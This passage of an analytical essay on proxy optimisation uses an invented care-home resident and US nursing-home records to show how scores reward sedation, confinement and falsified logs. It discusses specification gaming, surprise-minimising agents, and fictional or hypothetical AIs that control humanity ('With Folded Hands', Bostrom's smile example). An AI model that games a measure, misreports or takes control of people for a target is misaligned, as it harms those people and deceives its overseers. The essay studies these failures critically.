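To see which route an optimiser would take, suppose the unit scores Ruth's 30-day month by adding one point for each day without an incident and subtracting 0.1 points for each hour of staff time. All the figures are invented.

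| Action | Incident-free days | Staff hours | Score | With 6 off for sedation | With 5 off for confinement as well |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Do nothing | 20 | 0 | 20 | 20 | 20 |
| Find the cause | 27 | 40 | 23 | 23 | 23 |
| Sedate her | 29 | 2 | **28.8** | 22.8 | 22.8 |
| Confine her to her room | 28 | 5 | 27.5 | **27.5** | 22.5 |
| Leave minor incidents out of the log | 26 | 0 | 26 | 26 | **26** |

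Sedation scores much higher than finding the cause, which takes 40 hours of staff time while the sedative takes two. Even with no penalty for staff time, sedation would still win by 29 to 27, because in this example the drug keeps Ruth quiet on two more days than good care does. A larger staffing budget would therefore not change the winner. If the penalty is above 0.175 points an hour, finding the cause scores lower than even doing nothing.

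Now suppose the funder finds out about the sedatives and deducts 6 points for using them. Sedation falls to 22.8, and confinement now scores highest, at 27.5. If the funder deducts 5 points for confinement too, the unit scores highest by leaving minor incidents out of the log. After both penalties, Ruth's hip still hurts and the funder can no longer trust the log. Some American nursing homes similarly responded to official scoring of antipsychotic use by changing what they recorded.

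A third penalty, of more than 3 points, would put finding the cause first, 0.2 points ahead of sedation. But a manager could score higher by moving Ruth out. If the transfer took ten hours of paperwork and a silent resident got her bed, the month would score 29. The penalties also work only if the funder can detect each action, and under-recording is hard to detect almost by definition. Other remedies may work better than a list of penalties, which requires somebody to identify each route to a higher score before the optimiser finds it.

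### Four premises

The example depends on numbers chosen to make a point. The argument behind it is more general, and has four premises:

1. The measure improves when the system controls the person.
2. The system is able to control the person.
3. Control is cheaper than help, for at least as good a reading.
4. Nothing else in the objective counts against control.

If all four premises are true, an optimiser that compares control with help will choose control. This requires neither hostility towards Ruth nor a misinterpretation of what the brochure meant by "stabilisation". But each premise can be false, and then the conclusion doesn't follow.

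Some measures get worse when staff control the resident. If the unit counted the times Ruth went somewhere she had asked to go, locking her door would lower the count. But staff can produce good readings for incident-free days, compliance and intake without her agreement. Most of what a busy unit can easily count is probably like this, since it is easier to see whether a resident is quiet than whether she is doing what she wants. Staff could still falsify the count of outings, but they could do that without locking Ruth's door, so she could still go for her toast.

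Whether the system can control the person depends on what it has access to. A program that only drafts the staff rota can't sedate anyone, but it might put the carer who ignores Ruth on every night shift. Designers may also misjudge what the system is able to do. Krakovna and colleagues point out that false assumptions about a system's surroundings often involve details the designer never thought of. In their traffic example, the designer hadn't considered that the road network's software might have bugs for the program to find.

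Few objectives leave control entirely unpenalised. A home can lose its licence for locking residents in, and a nurse can lose her registration. But the scored example suggests that the argument can work with a weaker premise than the one listed. The penalties need only leave one bad option scoring higher than help. After the funder penalised both sedating and confining Ruth, finding the cause still scored lower than such an option.

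That leaves the claim that control is cheaper, which seems to me the easiest to dispute.

### When good care is the cheapest route

Good care is sometimes the most efficient way to get a quiet night. Suppose a carer discovers that Ruth sleeps through if someone turns her at midnight. This takes five minutes a night, or two and a half hours a month. The score is then 30 quiet days minus 0.25 for staff time, or 29.75, which is higher than the score with the sedative. An optimiser that maximised only this score would have her turned every night. Controlling a resident can also score lower than expected, because a sedated resident who falls adds an incident to the log and takes up more staff hours.

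This is a good objection, and it probably explains why many services with crude targets still treat most people decently. But an optimiser can compare the routes separately for each resident. Ruth gets turned because her trouble is easy to fix, while the man next door gets the sedative because nobody can find the cause of his shouting. Average care in the unit might look humane even though the residents who are hardest to help get the worst of it. The timing of the harm matters too. The score includes a fall that happens within the month, but a manager with a monthly target has little reason to notice a drug that weakens a resident slowly over a year.

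In *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses*, Holmstrom and Milgrom (1991) modelled when rewarding one task helps another, using an employer who wants a worker to do several things but can't measure all of them. One of their examples is teaching, where test scores capture basic skills but not curiosity. They mention a geography teacher in South Carolina who gave her students answers to a state test to improve her own rating.

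In Ruth's unit, call quiet nights task 1, which the employer can measure, and comfort task 2, which it can't. In the two-task case, the best bonus for quiet nights has the same sign as:

B₁ − B₂ × C₁₂/C₂₂

B₁ and B₂ are the benefits to the employer of a little more effort on each task. C₂₂ is positive and is the rate at which comfort work gets harder as the carer does more of it. C₁₂ describes how effort on one task affects the difficulty of the other. If the tasks compete for the carer's time, C₁₂ is positive and the bonus should be smaller, or negative. If a carer who has made Ruth comfortable finds it easier to keep her quiet, C₁₂ is negative, and a larger bonus for quiet nights also brings more comfort.

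Holmstrom and Milgrom also show that the best bonus can be zero. In their example, a homeowner hires a builder whose punctuality can be measured but whose attention to detail cannot. If the job is worthless without attention to detail, and the builder has limited effort to divide between the two, any bonus for punctuality draws all the effort away from detail, so the homeowner should pay a fixed wage. A fixed wage works in their model because people will do some work without a bonus and are willing to divide it as the employer asks. It has no direct equivalent in training a program, because a program learns nothing from a constant reward.

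The model mostly describes neglect, in which the carer spends so much time keeping Ruth quiet that she has none left for comforting her. Sedation can be worse, because it may itself harm Ruth. Holmstrom and Milgrom do consider a worker who manipulates the measure, and note that the employer must then weigh the effort wasted on manipulation against the real work the bonus encourages.

### The dark room

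Some researchers have made stability a program's entire objective. In information theory, the *surprise* of an event is −log p, where p is the event's probability under a model, so unlikely events are more surprising. If the model is a bell curve of fixed width centred on a thermostat's set point x*, the surprise of a reading x is a constant plus a multiple of (x − x*)², so minimising average surprise amounts to holding the reading at the set point.

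Berseth, Geng and colleagues (2019), in *SMiRL*, rewarded programs for reaching states that were likely given what they had already seen in the same episode. With no other reward, the programs learned to play Tetris, to keep a simulated humanoid from falling off a cliff, and to shoot enemies in the video game Doom. The researchers chose unstable environments, where disruptions happen whether or not the program acts. They warn that in a static environment the program may find a trivial way to keep everything the same. In one test, set in a haunted house, a program could escape its pursuers by reaching a room they couldn't enter, but it had to go through some unfamiliar doors first.

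These skills are useful when the surprises are fireballs and falling blocks, but in a care unit many of the surprises come from the residents. *Adapting Surprise Minimizing Reinforcement Learning Techniques for Transactive Control* (2021) applied the same kind of reward to a program that influences people's energy use. It notes that reducing the program's surprise is equivalent to reducing day-to-day changes in people's energy use. The paper presents this as a benefit because people can adjust their habits to a stable system instead of struggling to understand an unstable one. That is reasonable for electricity, and surprise is only one term in the reward, with an adjustable weight, but for Ruth, less day-to-day change could mean fewer concerts and no toast.

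The best-known objection to minimising surprise comes from neuroscience. According to Karl Friston's *free-energy principle*, living things act in ways that keep their surprise low. But then it is hard to see why they don't all find a dark, quiet room and stay there. In a 2012 dialogue with Friston and Clark about this "dark-room problem", Thornton, playing the information theorist, presents a dilemma. If surprise depends only on how often each sensation occurs, the theory implies that animals should sit in the dark. If it depends on whatever model the animal happens to have, the theory seems true by definition.

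Friston replies that surprise always depends on a model. In his notation, a dark room minimises H(s), the average unpredictability of the sensations s, whereas living things minimise H(s|m), their average surprise given a model m of the life they are adapted to. An animal that expects a rich environment would find the dark room very surprising and leave, while one adapted to caves would stay. A review of *Active Inference. The Free Energy Principle in Mind, Brain, and Behavior* adds that models differ between individuals as well as species, so what counts as surprising must be worked out case by case.

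This suggests that Ruth's set point should be her own normal life. The unit could note that she usually sits in the garden at ten, argues with the radio at six and goes for toast a couple of nights a week. A month of silence would then be a large deviation that someone would have to explain. In the variance example, the unit would aim for her ordinary variance of 6 instead of zero. Curing her distress would meet that target. Suppressing her choices would leave a variance of 4, missing the target by 2, and a sedative that removed all variation would miss it by 6.

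This is an improvement, but a single number is still easy to meet in the wrong way. If staff leave the variance from distress at 4 and cut the variance from her choices to 2, the total is also 6. The unit would need to know how much of the variation came from her choices, which the restlessness reading can't show.

A fuller model of her life has a different problem. If it only records which states are common, the least surprising thing Ruth can do is stay in the most common one, perhaps her armchair. Friston answers that a good model predicts that its owner will move about, so the unit's model would have to include where she usually is at each hour. But the unit then scores best when she keeps to that timetable. If the model predicts that Ruth will be in the garden at ten and she would rather stay in bed, the unit can improve its score by wheeling her out. Changing her mind was also part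 of her normal life, but it is difficult to express as a set point.

It also matters who is allowed to revise the model. Sun and Firestone, in *The Dark Room Problem*, point out that a mismatch between a prediction and the world can be removed by changing either one. A thirsty person who predicts that she is drinking can fetch some water or drop the prediction. If Ruth misses breakfast, the unit can find out why, or it can do less work and update its records to show that she doesn't eat breakfast. After four months of sedation, a model that learns from recent nights will treat sedation as normal for Ruth and alertness as a problem.

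Sun and Firestone also consider forbidding revisions, and cite the philosopher Colin Klein's doubts about it. Even "I drink when I'm thirsty" doesn't hold when the water is unsafe or the person is fasting, and adding an exception for every such case turns the prediction into a mere description of what people do. Van de Cruys, Friston and Clark reply in *Controlled Optimism* that some predictions about the body's basic needs are held so firmly from birth that they work as goals. That may be true of blood sugar, but it is less help with the garden. Ruth's illness is also progressive, so a baseline fixed when she was 78 would penalise staff for changes that no one can prevent, and might even push them to make her behave as she did then.

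In another of Klein's examples, a person lying in a dark room can predict quite accurately that she will grow hungry and then die, but that accuracy gives her no reason to get up and eat. The same problem applies to old age, because a model that predicts Ruth's decline will flag little as she declines. A baseline drawn from her own life is still much better than an empty log, provided that someone other than the optimiser maintains it and that Ruth, or someone who knows her well, can change it.

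### "With Folded Hands"

Writers have explored the same argument with much more powerful machines. Jack Williamson's story "With Folded Hands", which Astounding Science Fiction published in July 1947, is about a salesman named Underhill whose town fills with robots called humanoids. Their Prime Directive is "To Serve and Obey, And Guard Men from Harm". When Underhill drives through a red light, a humanoid politely explains that driving is too dangerous for humans and that every car will soon have a humanoid driver. Once everyone is "completely supervised", it adds, the town won't need police.

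By the end, the humanoids forbid people to do anything that could hurt them, and operate on the brains of those who object. Their inventor, who has spent years trying to stop them, comes back from surgery with no memory of his past and says he is happy. Underhill sits with folded hands because he has nothing left to do.

The humanoids really do keep people safe, and as far as the reader can tell they keep honest records, so they are not gaming a bad measure. Their failure is closer to that of a unit that measures stabilisation perfectly but never asks whether Ruth is enjoying her life. The story also anticipates the trouble with adding one penalty at a time. The humanoids say they exist to increase happiness as well as safety, so the misery of people under constant supervision ought to count against supervising them, but the humanoids treat the misery with surgery. The directive includes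 "obey" from the start, but when Underhill says he would rather run his own business and look after himself, a humanoid tells him the directive makes this impossible. Listing obedience as a value does not protect it, because guarding people from harm comes first.

Williamson invented all this, so the story is not evidence that it is likely. It assumes machines that nobody can resist and that can supervise everyone at almost no cost. It also assumes that the inventor put safety before obedience and left himself no way to change that priority. The story does show that a directive can sound entirely kind and still permit total control, even when the machines carry it out faithfully. *An Interview with Jack Williamson* (McCaffery, 1991) records two sources for the idea. In his notes, Williamson had written that the perfect machine would prove "perfectly destructive". Much later, he traced the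 story's emotional force to his early childhood on a remote ranch, where he felt overprotected by people he couldn't hate because he loved them. The control in that household came from affection and fear of accidents, and families and care homes can restrict people for the same reasons without optimising any score.

### "Make us smile"

In *Superintelligence* (2014), the philosopher Nick Bostrom imagines an extremely capable AI that is given the final goal "Make us smile" and paralyses people's facial muscles into permanent beaming smiles. He calls this *perverse instantiation*, which is much the same as specification gaming. Replacing smiles with happiness does not solve the problem. In Salon's *Our weird robot apocalypse* (2014), Bostrom imagines an AI that maximises happiness by putting electrodes in the brain's pleasure centres.

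An AI that acts directly on the muscles changes the reading without changing its usual cause, as a sedative can stop Ruth's calling without relieving her distress. The electrodes are a harder case because they act on the pleasure itself, so Bentham might have to accept them, as he would the drug that made Ruth blissful.

Bostrom's example assumes that the system can operate on everyone's face and that paralysis produces smiles more easily or more reliably than jokes do. Humans tend not to consider paralysis. In an article published by IEET, a technology ethics institute, the philosopher John Danaher attributes this to human biases and filters that an AI might lack.

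A common objection is that any AI clever enough to paralyse the world would know what its programmers meant. Bostrom answers that an AI can know this without having it as a goal. The objection has some force for today's language models, which usually interpret a request as its author intended. If asked to make Ruth smile, one would probably suggest a joke or some music she liked when she was young. But it matters how the system got its goal. If a company trained a program to increase the number of smiles a camera detected in the day room, the program's understanding of the word "smile" would not by itself change what the training rewarded.

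The example of Ruth's unit depends on much weaker assumptions than either story. The sedative already exists, a doctor can prescribe it, and giving it takes two hours of staff time a month. Everyone involved may know that "stabilisation" was supposed to mean something else. The example does assume that keeping a resident quiet takes less work than making them comfortable, and whether that is true varies from one resident to the next.

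## What care institutions did when scored on sedation, intake and completion

Ruth's unit is invented, but a nursing home in Virginia had much the same problem. A resident with dementia got upset and made noise at night when staff were slow to answer her call light. The home gave her an antipsychotic and named night-time yelling as the reason. Inspectors cited the home for using a chemical restraint, a drug that sedates someone without treating a medical symptom.

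The case appears in *Nursing Homes’ Inappropriate Use of Antipsychotic Drugs Poses a Risk to Residents*, the first of two briefs that the Inspector General of the US health department (HHS OIG) published in March 2026. Antipsychotics treat schizophrenia and similar illnesses, and they can make people drowsy. They carry the US drug regulator's most serious warning because they may increase the risk of death in elderly people with dementia. Federal rules forbid nursing homes to use them for the convenience of staff.

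Both briefs rely on the same 40 inspection reports from 2018 to 2021. The Inspector General's office chose these reports partly because they cited homes for misusing these drugs, and did not independently verify them. The reports show what some homes did and how, but not how many homes did it.

### Drugs for a quiet shift

In one home, a resident disliked being sprayed with the shower nozzle and was much calmer when staff poured water over her from a cup. She got antipsychotics for behaviour that the spraying had partly provoked, and nobody added bathing with a cup to her care plan. In Louisiana, nurses gave an 88-year-old a second dose almost every night, although his doctor had ordered it only for nights when he needed it. One nurse said they wanted to "keep it smooth sailing", but his records showed no disruptive behaviour.

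At another home, a psychologist noticed that a man with dementia seemed a little more agitated, and his doctor raised the dose. The man turned out to have pneumonia. He came back from hospital much better, even singing, but nobody reviewed the higher dose. His agitation was useful information about his health, but the home first responded by suppressing it.

These cases bear on the premise that control takes less work than help. A director of nursing told inspectors that medication was always the first approach because it is "fastest and easiest". A psychiatrist said a man on monthly injections would do fine without them, but that there were too few staff to deal with his behaviour. The cup fits the premise less well, because pouring water hardly takes longer than spraying it. Most of the work in good care was probably finding out what upset her and making sure the next shift knew.

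Staffing may matter less than these remarks suggest. *Long-Term Trends of Psychotropic Drug Use in Nursing Homes* (HHS OIG, 2022) compared homes by how much time registered nurses had for each resident. In homes where nurses had 15 minutes or less per resident each day, 81 per cent of long-stay residents had prescriptions for psychotropic drugs, a broad group that acts on the mind and includes antidepressants as well as antipsychotics. In homes where nurses had more than an hour, 75 per cent did. The gap is modest, and the homes may also have had different kinds of residents.

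These cases don't show that a measure caused the sedation. The official rating didn't reward the homes for quiet nights, and it penalised antipsychotic use. Staff wanted residents quiet because it made their shifts easier. The cases therefore support the claim that carers will control residents when it is convenient, but they leave open whether scoring homes on how quiet residents are would make carers do it more.

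### Leaving the count

The same homes also had a score to worry about. The Centers for Medicare and Medicaid Services (CMS), the federal agency that regulates nursing homes, has published each home's rate of antipsychotic use since 2012. In 2015 it added the rate for long-stay residents, those who have lived in a home for more than 100 days, to the star ratings that families use to choose a home. The measure leaves out residents with schizophrenia, Huntington's disease or Tourette's syndrome, because antipsychotics can be appropriate treatment for them. Put simply, the rate is:

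residents on antipsychotics without an excluding diagnosis ÷ all residents without an excluding diagnosis

If 30 of a home's 100 residents take antipsychotics, its rate is 30 per cent. If the home then records schizophrenia for 20 of those 30, the measure excludes them and the rate falls to 10 out of 80, or 12.5 per cent, although everyone is still taking the same tablets.

HHS OIG's *Nursing Homes Inappropriately Diagnosed Residents with Schizophrenia* (2026), the second brief, describes a home whose reported rate of antipsychotic use fell from more than 80 per cent to 5 per cent within a few years, as staff systematically added schizophrenia diagnoses to residents' records. If actual use had stayed at 80 per cent, the home would have had to diagnose about 79 of every 100 residents to report 5 per cent. Schizophrenia usually appears in the teens or early adulthood and rarely begins in old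 age.

Some homes added schizophrenia diagnoses systematically. Electronic records alerted nurses to any resident who took an antipsychotic and had no schizophrenia diagnosis. A nurse practitioner added the diagnosis for dozens of residents in a single day, after a call telling him that the drugs were "triggering something". Staff at several homes also sent CMS "corrections" to assessments that had been accurate. At two homes, staff said company officials had told them to use a "schizophrenia umbrella" of more than 200 conditions, including epilepsy and coma. Some staff objected, and one director of nursing reportedly refused to sign off assessments until they gave in.

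A false diagnosis combines two ways of improving the score, because it changes the resident's record and so excludes her from the score while she stays in the same bed. It can also harm her. Pharmacists are supposed to review each resident's drugs every month and question any without a good reason, and some doctors added a schizophrenia diagnosis to satisfy them. Staff sometimes mistook signs of infection for schizophrenia, and residents with dementia missed out on care meant for dementia. Families often didn't know about the diagnosis, and one court-appointed guardian learned of it only shortly before she had to report to the court.

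Staff at these homes said that the measure led to the false diagnoses, which is strong evidence that it did. A nurse at one home explained that the home routinely added the diagnoses "to help our quality measures". The measure gave homes a reason to hide sedation that it had not originally caused, and hiding it disabled some of the checks that might have ended it.

### A few homes or a national habit?

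The 2022 report examined national data for the same practice. In 2015, homes reported schizophrenia in their assessments to CMS for 6,465 residents aged 65 or over whose Medicare records showed no matching diagnosis that year or the year before. By 2019 the number had risen 194 per cent to 19,009, and more than three-quarters of that group had an antipsychotic prescription. A missing record doesn't prove a diagnosis is false, but one five-star home reported 36 residents with schizophrenia when Medicare records supported only three.

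The unsupported diagnoses were concentrated in certain homes. In 2019, at least a fifth of residents had one in 99 of the country's nearly 16,000 homes, and 88 per cent of those 99 were run for profit.

Other researchers found much less. Brown University School of Public Health's *Brown Study Challenges Common Perceptions of Antipsychotic Use in Nursing Homes* (2024) describes a study by Theresa Shireman's team of residents with dementia in 13,000 homes between 2009 and 2018, in which the share with an excluding diagnosis rose from 2.2 per cent to a peak of 2.9 per cent. Michigan Medicine's *Antipsychotic Use in Nursing Homes* adds that the team compared trends before and after the 2012 and 2015 policies and linked neither to an increase in new excluding diagnoses. But HMP Global Learning Network reports a study of nearly 3 million residents with dementia in which schizophrenia codes became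 more common after public reporting began. The University of Minnesota School of Public Health describes a significant increase among Black residents with dementia, which suggests that a small national average can hide a larger effect on one group.

The disagreement is partly about scale. The 194 per cent increase amounts to about 12,500 people in a country with roughly a million long-stay residents. That is around one in a hundred, not far from Shireman's increase of 0.7 percentage points. Whether the policies caused the increase nationally remains in dispute. But a practice that is rare nationally can still be routine in a particular home, so the national average offers little reassurance to residents of the 99 homes.

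### Did fewer people take the drugs?

The official rate of antipsychotic prescribing in nursing homes fell from 23.9 per cent in 2011 to 14.1 per cent in 2020, according to Brown University School of Public Health. CMS reports a fall of 38.4 per cent among long-stay residents between 2011 and the end of 2024.

False diagnoses could account for some of this, but probably not much. The 2022 report counted prescriptions directly and included people with schizophrenia, so relabelling a resident could not improve its figures. It found that antipsychotic use among older long-stay residents fell from 31 per cent in 2011 to 22 per cent in 2019. That nine-point drop is similar to the official one, so many homes did stop giving these drugs to some residents.

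It is harder to say how much of that decline the measure caused. Fashaw, Shireman and colleagues (2020), in *The Impact of Changing the CMS Nursing Home Compare 5-Star Ratings*, found that use was already falling before it counted towards the stars, and fell further in the quarter when the rating changed. Use also fell in other countries under different policies. *Trends in Falls and Medicine Use in Australian Long‐Term Care, 2014–2022* found large decreases in Australia and cites others in Ontario and the United Kingdom, where the decline followed clinical guidance. The American measure coincided with staff training, inspections and growing awareness of the drugs' dangers, any of which could have changed prescribing.

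The improvement was also uneven. *Impact of national partnership to improve dementia care on antipsychotic use duration* followed 38,275 residents with dementia who started an antipsychotic. During the first six months, average treatment fell only from 125.9 days to about 120.5 after the policies. The University of Maryland School of Pharmacy reports that use also dropped among residents with bipolar disorder, for whom the drugs can be recommended. CMS does not expect use to fall to zero, but the rate improves with every avoided prescription outside the excluded diagnoses, even when the resident needed the drug.

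### When one kind of control replaces another

While antipsychotic use fell, the share of residents taking anticonvulsants rose from 28 to 40 per cent. These drugs treat epilepsy and some nerve pain, but can also sedate. The share taking any psychotropic drug stayed at about 80 per cent from 2011 to 2019, and the Inspector General's office concluded that use had shifted from one category of drug to another.

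The figures don't establish that conclusion, though it may be right. A resident who takes an antidepressant and an antipsychotic, and then stops the antipsychotic, still counts towards the 80 per cent, so sedation could have fallen while the total stayed level. The office also didn't review medical records, so it couldn't tell how many anticonvulsants were prescribed for pain and how many to keep residents quiet. The two trends occurred together, and substitution is a plausible explanation for some of the change.

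The evidence is better for an earlier substitution. In the 1980s and 1990s, homes commonly controlled restless residents by tying them to a bed or chair. According to LTCCC (2018), an advocacy group for people in long-term care, homes physically restrained 21.1 per cent of residents in 1991, 5 per cent in 2007 and 1 per cent in 2016. A 1987 law restricted the practice, and from 2002 the government published each home's restraint rate.

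In *The Effects of Public Reporting on Physical Restraints and Antipsychotic Use*, Konetzka, Brauner and colleagues (2014) examined whether nursing homes had replaced physical restraints with antipsychotics. They studied residents with severe cognitive impairment in six states from 1999 to 2008, and compared homes whose restraint rates became public with homes that did not have to report. According to the trade publication McKnight's, they found that public reporting of restraints increased the use of antipsychotics. Because the study had a comparison group, it is the strongest evidence from American nursing homes that scoring homes on one form of control increased their use of another. The same pattern appeared in the example of Ruth's funder, but in the opposite order, since here regulators penalised confinement first and then had to deal with sedation.

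The fall in restraints was still a great improvement for many people, and I doubt that the drugs cancelled all of it. CMS removed restraints from the star ratings in 2019 because so few homes still used them that the measure hardly distinguished between homes. The legal limits on restraints remain, but Skilled Nursing News' *‘Little Opportunity to Prepare’* (2026) reports that CMS will retire the measure altogether in January 2027.

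Since 2020, Dutch law has treated psychotropic drugs as involuntary care when doctors prescribe them outside the guidelines to people who can't consent. Albers, Wouters and colleagues (2026), in *Trends in psychotropic drug use in nursing home residents with dementia*, followed 17,738 residents of dementia units. The share with a regular prescription for any of five kinds of psychotropic drug fell from 48.3 per cent in 2016 to 42.7 per cent in 2023. It was already falling before the law, but it fell by an extra 0.14 percentage points a quarter after the law and a new care standard took effect. This is only suggestive, because the study had no comparison group and the pandemic started at the same time. But the law requires doctors to justify each prescription, so a home can't comply by improving its average.

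### Repairing the measure

CMS told the Inspector General that the inspection system had worked, because its own inspectors had found these cases. It had begun routine audits of schizophrenia records in 2023, and it lowers the ratings of homes that fail them. But when the audits began, Fortune (2023) reported that officials had no plans to tell the relatives of wrongly diagnosed residents.

In January 2026 CMS changed the measure to check prescriptions and diagnoses against insurance claims instead of relying on what homes report. Patrick Connole reports that the national average, previously 14.5 per cent, rose as a result. The change is good because a home must now produce medical bills to support a false diagnosis. But it doesn't address a switch to anticonvulsants, which the measure still doesn't count.

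CMS rejected recommendations aimed at medical directors and pharmacists, saying it has authority only over the homes. It also said it lacked the money to help homes individually. HHS OIG still lists all three recommendations from the second brief as unimplemented.

The American Health Care Association, which lobbies for nursing homes, disputed how much the briefs prove, calling the 40 inspections a "very small subset" that does not reflect national trends (The Spokesman-Review, *Nursing homes falsely label patients schizophrenic to sedate them, OIG says*). The subset is very small, and the fall in prescriptions gives some support to the claim that it does not reflect national trends. ASCP (2026), the consultant pharmacists' society, blames the measure for "driving these practices" and wants one that separates appropriate from inappropriate use.

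In March 2026 CMS was considering letting homes leave out of the count any antipsychotic use that they could show was appropriate. The schizophrenia exclusion was also an attempt to separate appropriate use from the rest, and homes supplied the evidence for it. A broader exclusion would be fairer to residents who need the drug, but it would also give homes more ways to take someone out of the count. Skilled Nursing News reported that, as of December 2026, CMS had not changed the technical specifications that took effect in January.

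### Feeding tubes and weight targets

There is good evidence that raising a person's measured food intake can fail to help them, but less evidence that scoring intake is to blame. A feeding tube through the wall of the stomach delivers a measured amount of food however little a person wants to eat. In 2012 the physician Joan Teno and colleagues reported on 36,492 American nursing home residents with advanced dementia who had begun to have trouble eating. About 5 per cent had a tube inserted within a year. After adjusting for differences between the groups, the study found that those with tubes lived no longer than those without (hazard ratio 1.03, 95 per cent interval 0.94 to 1.13). The study was not a randomised trial, but its result makes a large survival benefit unlikely.

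The tubes can also lead to other kinds of control, because a confused person may try to pull one out. In a 2011 survey of bereaved relatives in five states, Teno's team found that about 26 per cent of people with a tube had been physically restrained because of it, and 29 per cent had been given drugs for the same reason. A third of relatives thought the tube had improved the person's quality of life, and almost a quarter regretted it.

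Nursing homes could gain financially from tube feeding. In 2004, Susan Mitchell and colleagues compared residents with advanced dementia in one Boston nursing home. Over six months, care from the home's staff cost about $4,200 for each person fed by hand and $2,400 for each person with a feeding tube, yet at least 26 states paid homes more for tube-fed residents. The study was small, but it shows a home saving staff time and earning more for the option that restricted the resident, as the argument about Ruth's unit assumes.

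The evidence doesn't establish that intake scores caused the use of feeding tubes. American regulators track weight loss in nursing homes, but hospitals insert most of the tubes, and relatives often agree because they fear that the person will starve. Regulators went on tracking weight between 2000 and 2014, yet tube use fell from 11.7 to 5.7 per cent of residents with advanced dementia who had become unable to feed themselves. Doctors had learned that the tubes didn't help, and professional bodies had begun to recommend careful feeding by hand.

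Eating-disorder wards rely on weight much more openly, and with better reason. In anorexia, starvation is life-threatening and makes it harder to think clearly, so gaining weight is part of getting better. A ward may set a weekly target and restrict exercise or time away from the ward until the patient reaches it. But patients can meet the target without recovering, for instance by drinking a lot of water before being weighed. Staff may respond by supervising them more closely, so the attempt to protect the measure leads to more control over patients.

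Patients' own accounts are mixed. Angela Guarda and colleagues asked people admitted to an eating-disorder programme whether they needed to be there. Of 46 who said no at first, 20 had changed their minds two weeks later. Some may simply have learned what to say, but many may have been thinking more clearly once they were eating. Jacinta Tan and colleagues interviewed 29 young women with anorexia and found broad support for compulsory treatment when it was needed to save a life. Their relationships with parents and staff mattered more to them than whether anyone had restricted their choices. Neither study compared wards with and without weight targets, so they show how control can feel under such a target but not what effect the target had.

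### Who counts as having finished

A completion rate depends heavily on how completion is defined. NHS Talking Therapies, England's public service for anxiety and depression, counts a course as finished if the person had at least two treatment sessions before discharge. Someone who stops coming after the second session therefore counts as having finished, and the recovery figures leave out anyone who stops after the first. In the year to March 2023, about 1.2 million referrals led to a first session and about 670,000 ended in a finished course. The service reported that half of those who finished had recovered, close to its national target.

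If nobody else recovered, the rate among everyone who started would be little more than a quarter. Judging the service by that rate would be too harsh, because some people need only one session of advice and others move to more suitable care. But the headline figure also leaves out people who left because the first session was distressing. The definition hides some failures, but it doesn't make anyone stay, so it isn't evidence of control.

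English drug-treatment services define completion more strictly. A person completes successfully if a clinician judges them free of dependence and they don't return within six months. The official rate is the share of everyone in treatment who meet this definition, so dropouts count against the service. In 2012 the government began paying services in eight pilot areas partly by results. Thomas Mason and colleagues compared these areas with the rest of England and found that people in the pilots became less likely to complete treatment and more likely to decline to continue. The payment scheme apparently reduced completion, though the study can't show exactly why.

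Maine provides clearer evidence of exclusion. In the early 1990s, the state began tying funding for addiction programmes to results such as abstinence at discharge. Yujing Shen compared clients whose results counted towards the funding contracts with Medicaid clients, whose results did not. The share of clients with the most severe problems fell by 7 per cent in the first group and rose by 2 per cent in the second. The contracts are the most likely cause of this difference, because both groups attended programmes in the same state at the same time. The programmes seem to have improved their scores partly by treating fewer of the people least likely to succeed.

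### A target for broken hips

Some targets do help people, including people as frail as Ruth. In 2010 the English health service began paying hospitals extra for each older patient with a broken hip, but only if the patient's care met every item on a short list. The list included surgery within 36 hours, assessment by a specialist in the care of older people, and a plan to prevent further falls.

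David Metcalfe and colleagues compared England with Scotland, which had no such payment, using records of more than a million English patients between 2000 and 2016. After the payments began, the 30-day death rate fell by 1.7 percentage points more in England than in Scotland. They estimated that the scheme had prevented about 7,600 deaths by 2016. England had also set up a national database of hip fractures in 2007, so some of the improvement may have come from hospitals seeing how they compared with others.

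This target was difficult to game because the hospital was paid for actions that help the patient. It could not earn the money by keeping her quiet, because she still had to be operated on and seen by a specialist. Hospitals also had little room to choose easier patients, because a broken hip shows on an X-ray and the ambulance usually goes to the nearest emergency department. Staff could perhaps have recorded a hurried assessment as a proper one. But researchers could check independently whether the recorded care was doing any good by looking at the death rate, because payment did not depend on it and hospitals can't easily hide deaths.

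## When optimising a proxy leaves the person worse off: the formal results

The English hip-fracture payments worked partly because the required care covered much of what the patients needed, whereas a count of quiet nights covers far less of what Ruth needs. *Consequences of Misaligned AI* (Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, 2020) models what happens to everything a score leaves out when an optimiser maximises the score. The paper is about AI systems, but the mathematics applies equally to a manager with a target.

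### What happens to unmeasured features

The model describes the state of the world as a list of numbers, one for each feature that matters to the person. Ruth's list might include how calm she is, how free of pain she is, how much she sees her daughter and how much of the day she spends as she chooses. Three quantities depend on the list:

- The true value, U, rises whenever one feature rises and the others stay the same.
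- The proxy, Û, rises with each feature it includes, but it includes only some of them.
- The cost, C, rises with every feature, measured or not, and only states with C ≤ 0 are possible.

The cost stands for whatever stops the unit from giving Ruth everything at once, such as a shortage of staff time. Each feature also has a floor, the lowest value it can take. In the model, the optimiser can move from one state to another in any way, as long as it eventually pushes the proxy to its maximum.

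Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell prove that if the optimiser settles in such a state, every unmeasured feature is at its minimum. To see why, suppose the unit has settled and Ruth still has an hour a day to spend as she likes. If staff take away ten minutes of it, the score doesn't change, because it doesn't include her free time, and they save a little effort. They can use that effort to keep her calm, which raises the score, so it wasn't at its maximum. The same argument applies to the next ten minutes, and to every other unmeasured feature, until each is at its minimum.

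In one of their examples, a website recommends content, and its designers care about advertising revenue, the quality of people's engagement, the variety of content and the wellbeing of the community. They put only revenue and engagement into the proxy. As the program optimises the proxy, true value rises for a while, levels off and then falls. The same happens whichever two of the four features the proxy includes.

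### Calm and free time

Neth (2026), in *Against Proxy Optimization*, gives an example small enough to work through by hand. It has two features, x and y, which for Neth might be happiness and beauty. For Ruth, let x be her calm, which the unit measures, and y the time she spends as she chooses, which it doesn't. Neither can fall below zero. True value is x + y, and the unit can afford only states where

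2ˣ + 2ʸ ≤ 20

Each extra point of either feature takes twice the resources of the one before. Raising calm from 2 to 3 takes 4 units of resources, and from 3 to 4 takes 8. Keeping the two features equal is therefore most efficient, and the best possible state is about (3.32, 3.32), worth 6.64. A unit that maximises calm alone ends near (4.25, 0), worth 4.25.

Suppose Ruth starts at (3, 3), which uses 16 of the 20 units. If the unit first spends its spare resources on calm, and only then starts taking away free time, she passes through these states:

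| Stage | Calm | Free time | True value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 3 | 3 | 6 |
| Spare resources all spent on calm | 3.58 | 3 | 6.58 |
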